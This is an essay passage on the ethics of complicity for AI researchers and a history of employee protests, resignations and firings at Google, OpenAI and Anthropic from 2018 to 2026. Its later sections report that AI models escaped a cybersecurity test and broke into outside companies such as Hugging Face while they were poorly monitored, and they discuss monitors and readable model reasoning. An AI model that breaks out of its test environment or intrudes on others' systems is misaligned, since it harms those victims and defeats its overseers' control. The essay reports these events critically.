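Calculations like these treat an act as harmless if it makes no difference. Philosophers have found cases where this seems wrong. Jonathan Glover gave the best-known one in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which cites weapons scientists as an example of people who use this excuse.

A hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and eats it, so each has plainly harmed somebody. The next week the bandits don't want to harm anyone, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

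Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, a person who does a hundredth of what produces a noticeable harm is responsible for a hundredth of it. This is a good reply to researchers who write in impact statements that they see no danger in a small improvement, since each improvement contributes a share of any harm they cause together.

The replaceable researcher has a better excuse than the bandits, because someone else will do the work anyway, whereas each bandit who stays at home leaves the villagers with a hundred more beans between them. Glover thought this excuse was sometimes sound, but that people use it too readily, because a refusal can have other effects, such as encouraging colleagues to refuse or making the public take notice. He was less sympathetic to people who refuse purely to keep their own hands clean when it will do nobody else any good.

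In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replaced the bandits with a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit also considered two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have been enough to kill. Neither person changes whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

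Hinton defends himself partly by pointing out that many people developed AI together. That is a good reason not to give him all the credit or all the blame. On Parfit's view, though, it doesn't excuse the group, and each member still has to consider what the group is doing.

Yet Parfit also thought that replaceability matters. In another of his examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. You should save the ten. If you credited yourself with saving a quarter of the miners, you would stay, because twenty-five is more than ten, and the ten would die.

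Parfit's view is harder to apply to a researcher who is sure the others will go ahead regardless. They would all do better to stop, but this researcher can't make the others stop, and may reasonably ask what good refusing alone would do.

The argument from complicity applies even when one person's refusal would change nothing. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), discussed the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which more than a thousand heavy bombers took part. The city would still have burned if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in a group's actions are accountable for those actions, however little difference they made themselves. On this view, an AI researcher who works on a company's project is responsible for it even if many others would have taken the job.

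That doesn't settle whether the project is wrong. Many people who work on AI believe that its benefits justify its risks, and if they are right, they don't need the excuse that someone else would have done it. The excuse isn't enough if they are wrong, because they would still be complicit. But people who care only about results will ask why anyone should refuse a job that a worse person would then take.

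### Building it before someone worse does

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who hates chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research faster. Someone who judges only by results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and the commitments they live by.

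Some founders of AI companies have gone further than George, because they set up the laboratory. Their argument is that careful people should build advanced AI before careless people do. This is a different claim from replaceability. A replaceable researcher makes little difference, whereas a careful builder expects to make a large one. The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build the technology soon, whatever careful people do.
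2. The company that gets there first will have a large influence on how safely things go.
3. Careful people will still be careful when they are in the lead, despite competition and the need for money.
4. Having another company in the race won't add more danger than their care removes.

The first premise, that someone else would build it, was reasonable in 2026, when companies in the United States and China were all trying to. But builders can carry on after the premise stops being true. Rotblat's colleagues began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first, and nearly all of them stayed after that fear had gone.

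Careful AI developers can influence other developers. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy of strengthening its safeguards as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Such a call carries more weight from a company that would lose money from a pause.

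There is less reason to think that careful people stay careful. The New Yorker reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders insisted that their work never be used for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee it. By the end of 2025, the Pentagon was offering its staff Gemini, Google DeepMind's AI model.

The evidence on racing bears most on the fourth premise. Worried people founded several of the competitors. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave advanced AI to Google, and the people who started Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI partly over safety. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model that suggests why this might be dangerous. In the model, each team decides how much care to take, and care slows it down. The most advanced team wins, and the less care it has taken, the more likely it is to cause a disaster.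 Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. So does letting the teams know how far ahead or behind they are, since a team that knows it is slightly behind can catch up by cutting corners.

The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. Real companies are more complicated, and their situation may be less hopeless. If a company would rather go slowly as long as its rivals do too, it mainly lacks a way to check on them, which governments could help provide.

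The argument depends partly on how much risk the extra competition adds, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careless company has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a careful one has a 15 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 25 per cent. If it joins and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the risk falls to 21 per cent. But if the competition leaves both companies less time for testing and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, the total is 26 per cent, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

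Bengio disputes the difference between 15 and 25 per cent. He doesn't believe that any company or country is ready to build such AI safely. Taking care helps only if the careful company knows what to do, and if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds one first. If the careful company's risk were 23 per cent, its joining would lower the total by less than one point, even if it didn't speed up the race at all. Bengio also notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. They can't all be right, and if each acts on the claim, together they create the race they all say they fear.

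Neither side can settle this without better evidence about how much safer the careful companies are.

Hinton, too, was not convinced that Anthropic should press on because China might otherwise get there first, though he was glad the company warned people about the dangers, Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He described a choice between working for the most careful company, in the hope that it wins, and trying to slow everything down, and said he preferred to slow down.

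An employee has a narrower choice than a founder, because the company will exist whether or not the employee works there. Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, since people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. He still asks those who put safety first to leave, because he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, on the fatalism of colleagues who accept the race and try to make their own part of it safe.

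Bengio has an interest in the matter, as LawZero needs staff. His advice also has a drawback. When an engineer or safety researcher leaves, the company can soon find someone nearly as productive, but the replacement may be less worried and less willing to object. The project may then continue at almost the same speed with much less care.

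## Protest and resignation inside AI companies, 2018 to 2026

An employee who thinks their company is doing harm can object without leaving. Since 2018, people at AI companies have petitioned their managers and governments, worked with outside evaluators and resigned publicly. Companies have sometimes conceded, and have fired some of the objectors.

### Project Maven

In March 2018 Google's employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google told them the software only flagged images for people to check. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. More than 4,000 employees eventually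 signed, and about a dozen resigned.

Google gave the protesters much of what they wanted. In June it told staff it wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The contract was still small, though leaked emails suggested it might grow to $250 million a year. Google also had reason to fear losing engineers, since few people then had their skills and many companies wanted to hire them.

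The protest didn't stop Project Maven. Other companies, notably Palantir, did the work instead, and in February 2024 American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. A year later Google deleted the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. But the protesters had asked Google to stay out of warfare, and on Kutz's view of complicity, staying out has some value even if another company takes the contract, although someone who cares only about results might say that the protesters achieved very little.

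Google was less accommodating afterwards. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, objected when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru says Google then fired her, but Google says she resigned. More than 2,000 colleagues signed a protest letter. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government.

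### The right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. The company expected departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after journalists found out about the agreements.

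In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned too. They had led a team meant to work out how to control superintelligence. When OpenAI formed the team, it promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike took a similar job at Anthropic.

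The next month, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill quotes their argument that when AI companies lack effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Confidentiality agreements prevented this by allowing employees to raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring the problem. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after those channels failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

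Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That complaint is fair when judging whether OpenAI was reckless. But the group's demands don't depend on the details, because people can object to restrictions on speaking out without knowing what information is being withheld.

OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, which was the clearest success of the year. Anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company was still silencing people, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill*. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them argue that OpenAI was betraying its mission by abandoning its nonprofit roots. Less than two weeks later,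 Fortune reported, several of them also signed an open letter on the subject to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In May OpenAI announced that its nonprofit parent would keep control. It credited talks with the two attorneys general, so the former employees may have helped.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team at Anthropic that studied safeguards for its models, resigned in February 2026 and posted his farewell letter online. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and the organisation to act on their values under pressure, and that he planned to return to Britain and perhaps study poetry. Millions of people saw the letter, but it accused Anthropic of nothing specific and made no demand, and there is no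 sign that Anthropic changed anything because of it.

The economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She argued that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knew how to prevent.

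Hitzig accepted that OpenAI needed money, and suggested alternatives. Businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access, for example, or an independent body could have binding power over how the company used people's conversations. OpenAI replied that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see the conversations. Hitzig's objection did not stop the advertising test, but it was specific enough that OpenAI had to make promises that critics can later use against it.

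### We Will Not Be Divided

At the end of that month the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its ban on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", while his department negotiated with Google and OpenAI for similar work.

Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they argued that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The open letter was a sensible response because it let each company see that its rival's staff objected too. The Decoder reported that more than 100 people who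 worked on AI at Google wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget soon counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signatories withheld their names, which suggests that many feared for their jobs or prospects.

Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Then the Pentagon carried out its threat, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said the agreement respected both limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "safety theater", Fortune (2026) reported on 10 March. Altman conceded the deal had looked rushed, and OpenAI added stricter wording about surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned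 over the agreement.

By then nearly 900 people had signed the letter, and employees of both companies had filed a brief in court in support of Anthropic, their competitor. They had not stopped OpenAI from taking the work, but they may have made it harder to take without any limits. Outsiders can't easily check how well those limits work on classified systems.

### Pacing the Frontier

These protests were all about what companies did with AI or how they treated their critics, whereas "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was about how fast anyone should develop it. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test. They broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had contained the break-in and told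 the police days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

The petition is only a few sentences long. Its signatories noted that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI systems would improve faster than people could understand or control them. Society may therefore need the option to slow development, but no company or country wants to do so alone, and the means to coordinate a slowdown don't yet exist. So the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

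They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the ability to pause later. The petition doesn't specify the tools. One would presumably let inspectors confirm that a rival is not secretly training a new model in its data centre, much as inspectors check nuclear sites.

Some signatories added comments, several of which appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought failing to plan for one "would be negligent". His colleague Geoff Penington had once wished big improvements in training were easier to find, but now wrote, "I kind of wish it was harder".

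There were 1,134 signatures at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list made that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 people signed anonymously. The total was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote a day later, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison reported it on 2 August.

On the first evening, Andrew Trask, who works on privacy in AI, compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results.

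| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn doesn't check where people work, so its totals can include contractors and former employees, and they omit anyone without a profile. Google's figure is the least reliable. The petition lists its Google signatories only by company, and they include a security officer for media companies that use Google's cloud service. But Google has far more than 10,219 employees, so Trask must have divided by something closer to DeepMind's staff. The true share is therefore probably below 1.9 per cent for DeepMind, and it is tiny for Google as a whole.

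The order of the companies is more reliable, because Anthropic would need nearly three times as many employees as LinkedIn shows for its share to fall to OpenAI's. The gap doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff were three times as worried, since their chief executive had signed and the company endorsed the petition, which made signing easy. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief scientist signed, but Altman was not among the prominent signatories. A low share also doesn't mean that everyone else disagreed. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and many employees may never have considered the petition.

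Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence since long before ChatGPT, thought the petition was "softpedaling". The petition opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is small or very large. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement about it by praising the better commutes it might bring.

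He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because he thought the public would take it to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. He thought mentioning security measures and oversight as reasons to buy time was misleading, because neither would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He wanted the petition to ask for an option to *stop* before automated research got out of control. Still, he was glad the petition existed, and he praised its clear description of automated AI research.

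Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and would have liked a stronger opening sentence, but he thought the authors had said about as much as they could without losing signatures. He thought the word "stop" would have driven many people away, and that vagueness about the risks let people sign who agreed that tools were needed but disagreed about what might go wrong. He saw security and oversight as necessary, even if not sufficient.

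Which of them is right depends on what the petition was for. A vague sentence can attract many signatures, and a politician who sees more than a thousand names may pay attention. But some signatories stated their beliefs much more candidly on their own than in the petition. Signing also had no effect on their own work, and an engineer who signed could continue automating AI research.

A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the petition would work. This reader argued that employees succeed with open letters when they put pressure on their own managers, but this letter tried to change the policy of a government that doesn't like to share control over military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because policymakers know they can't judge the subject themselves, and a credible public warning makes it politically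 safer for them to act.

The first results support both readings of the petition. The companies supported it, and two days after its publication Axios reported that Altman had discussed a "need" to slow down. On 4 September the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together on pacing, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). But the petition had not asked OpenAI to refrain from training more powerful models, and on 28 August, a month after the petition was published, the company began training one significantly more powerful than any it had released.

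### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon signed the petition as an employee of Anthropic. About six weeks later he resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that soon had more than 100 million views. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, but he criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were racing to build superintelligence first because they didn't trust anyone else to do it carefully. This is close to accusing OpenAI of negligence and Anthropic of recklessness.

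Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He was attacking the excuse that somebody else would do the work. Researchers could call for different conditions without resigning, so his appeal also applied to those who kept their jobs.

Two senior researchers at Anthropic agreed with much of what he wrote and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible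 competitors.

Their agreement made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss as the complaint of one unhappy employee. It also raises the question of whether the two of them should stay. Both work on making AI safer, so they may reduce the danger more by staying than by leaving, which is part of the argument for careful builders. But Hubinger's estimate of the risk is far higher than people accept from any other industry, and it is hard to see what would persuade someone to leave if this doesn't.

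Coxon's sacrifice was real, though people sometimes exaggerate it. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. The company was preparing to go public and might have been worth almost $2 trillion. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answers the common suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however.

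One fair criticism of the warning is that, like the 2024 letter, it described a general danger and exposed no particular misconduct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure would lead it to do later. Another is that the remedy, "different conditions", is vague, since it could mean anything from better monitoring to an international ban. People who share LeCun's doubts about language models will think the warning overblown, and Coxon himself called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

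Anthropic might also reply that it had begun to change. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Both companies had paused some work that summer after their models broke into outside computer systems. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among researchers, but the break-ins would probably have forced the companies to act anyway.

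### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular. OpenAI and the three disagree about why they were fired.

OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" when it fired three safety researchers, the Associated Press reported (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose the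 details.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact with METR, which the company had asked to investigate the break-in independently. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that managers told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had done it.

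Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Today's models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can check it for signs of bad intentions, but some new designs could make such checks impossible. Such an agreement requires talking to people outside OpenAI. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

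Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but they did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The disappearing messages don't settle whether the researchers leaked secrets, because both leakers and people who are careful about privacy use them. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

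Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is correct. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle information like anybody else. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its refusal to explain harms their former colleagues, who now don't know which conversations with outside experts could end their careers and so have reason to avoid them. The researchers asked OpenAI to write clear rules for such work, which it could do without revealing anything about the dismissals. They also asked it to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and not to develop models that people can't monitor.

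Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and wanted him to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. They gave him until 13 November to answer eleven sets of questions, but as members of the minority party they could do little to force him.

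According to the same letter, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. After the break-in, OpenAI built new monitors. OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, the monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead.

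### What the law protects

American law would probably not have helped those two employees much if they had taken their warning to the government and OpenAI had fired them. Sayidali and colleagues explain that no single federal law covers whistleblowers. The law that protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public applies only to government employees. Laws for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and testing a dangerous model with poor monitoring isn't illegal. Most state laws also protect only people who report a violation of the law, though New York's is broader.

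California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, protects staff who report safety risks only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who notices poor monitoring would find it difficult to know in advance whether it might cause that much harm. The Hugging Face break-in apparently fell far below that threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the European Union's AI law.

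In May 2025 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and several senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would extend the standard of "substantial and specific" danger to people who work on AI at private companies, so they would be protected without having to identify a broken law, and it would stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill, but it went to another committee and stayed there. In June 2026 Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes eventually. This version also covers contractors.

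In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached a vote of the full House. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the beginning of December. So federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal, despite the dismissals, the lawmakers' letter and the attention Coxon received.

Even a good law would leave gaps. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. A law against retaliation helps only if the employee can show that the stated reason is false or incomplete. The three researchers would face another difficulty, because whistleblower laws mainly cover reports to managers or the authorities, and METR is neither. Much of the useful contact between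 safety researchers and outsiders is ordinary technical work, which clear company rules would protect better than a whistleblower law.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress strengthened protection for whistleblowers in finance only after the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that Congress already has enough evidence about AI to act before a disaster.

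### Staying, protesting and leaving

People who stay can fix problems directly because they have access to the models and the information. Korbak and Balesni helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which no outsider could have done alone. But they depend on managers who listen. The two employees who warned about monitoring correctly identified the problem months in advance, but their warning made no difference until the models had broken into another company.

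Protest has worked best when employees made a narrow demand that their own company could easily meet. Google could give up a small contract, and OpenAI could stop enforcing agreements that had embarrassed it. The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter made a demand that would have lost the companies the Pentagon as a customer, and it achieved less. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the companies for nothing, which helps explain why they were happy to support it. It was also the least frightening to sign, since about a quarter of its first signatories were anonymous, compared with about half for the letter on military use and six of the thirteen in 2024.

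The most powerful protest by employees of an AI company sought to reinstate its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought him back and resigned. He returned within five days, and most of the board left. The employees had a financial motive, since a sale of their shares was at risk, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Still, a company can ignore 3 per cent of its staff much more easily than 90 per cent, and nobody has organised a threat of that size over safety.

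Leaving lets people speak more freely, and Coxon reached a far larger audience than the petition he had signed. Parnas also gained attention by resigning from the missile defence panel, but he gave technical reasons that the project's supporters had to answer. Hitzig likewise objected to a particular decision, while Sharma's letter and, to a lesser extent, Coxon's gave the companies little to answer. Resignation also works only once, and it seems to do the most good when people who stay confirm what the person leaving said, as Hubinger and Marks did.

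All three responses depend on the company needing its researchers. Google's engineers were hard to replace in 2018, and so was nearly the whole staff of OpenAI in 2023. Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organise while they still have it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still choose most of the problems, so a walkout there at the end of 2026 would do serious damage. If Anthropic automates the choice of problems too, its managers could carry on without the researchers.
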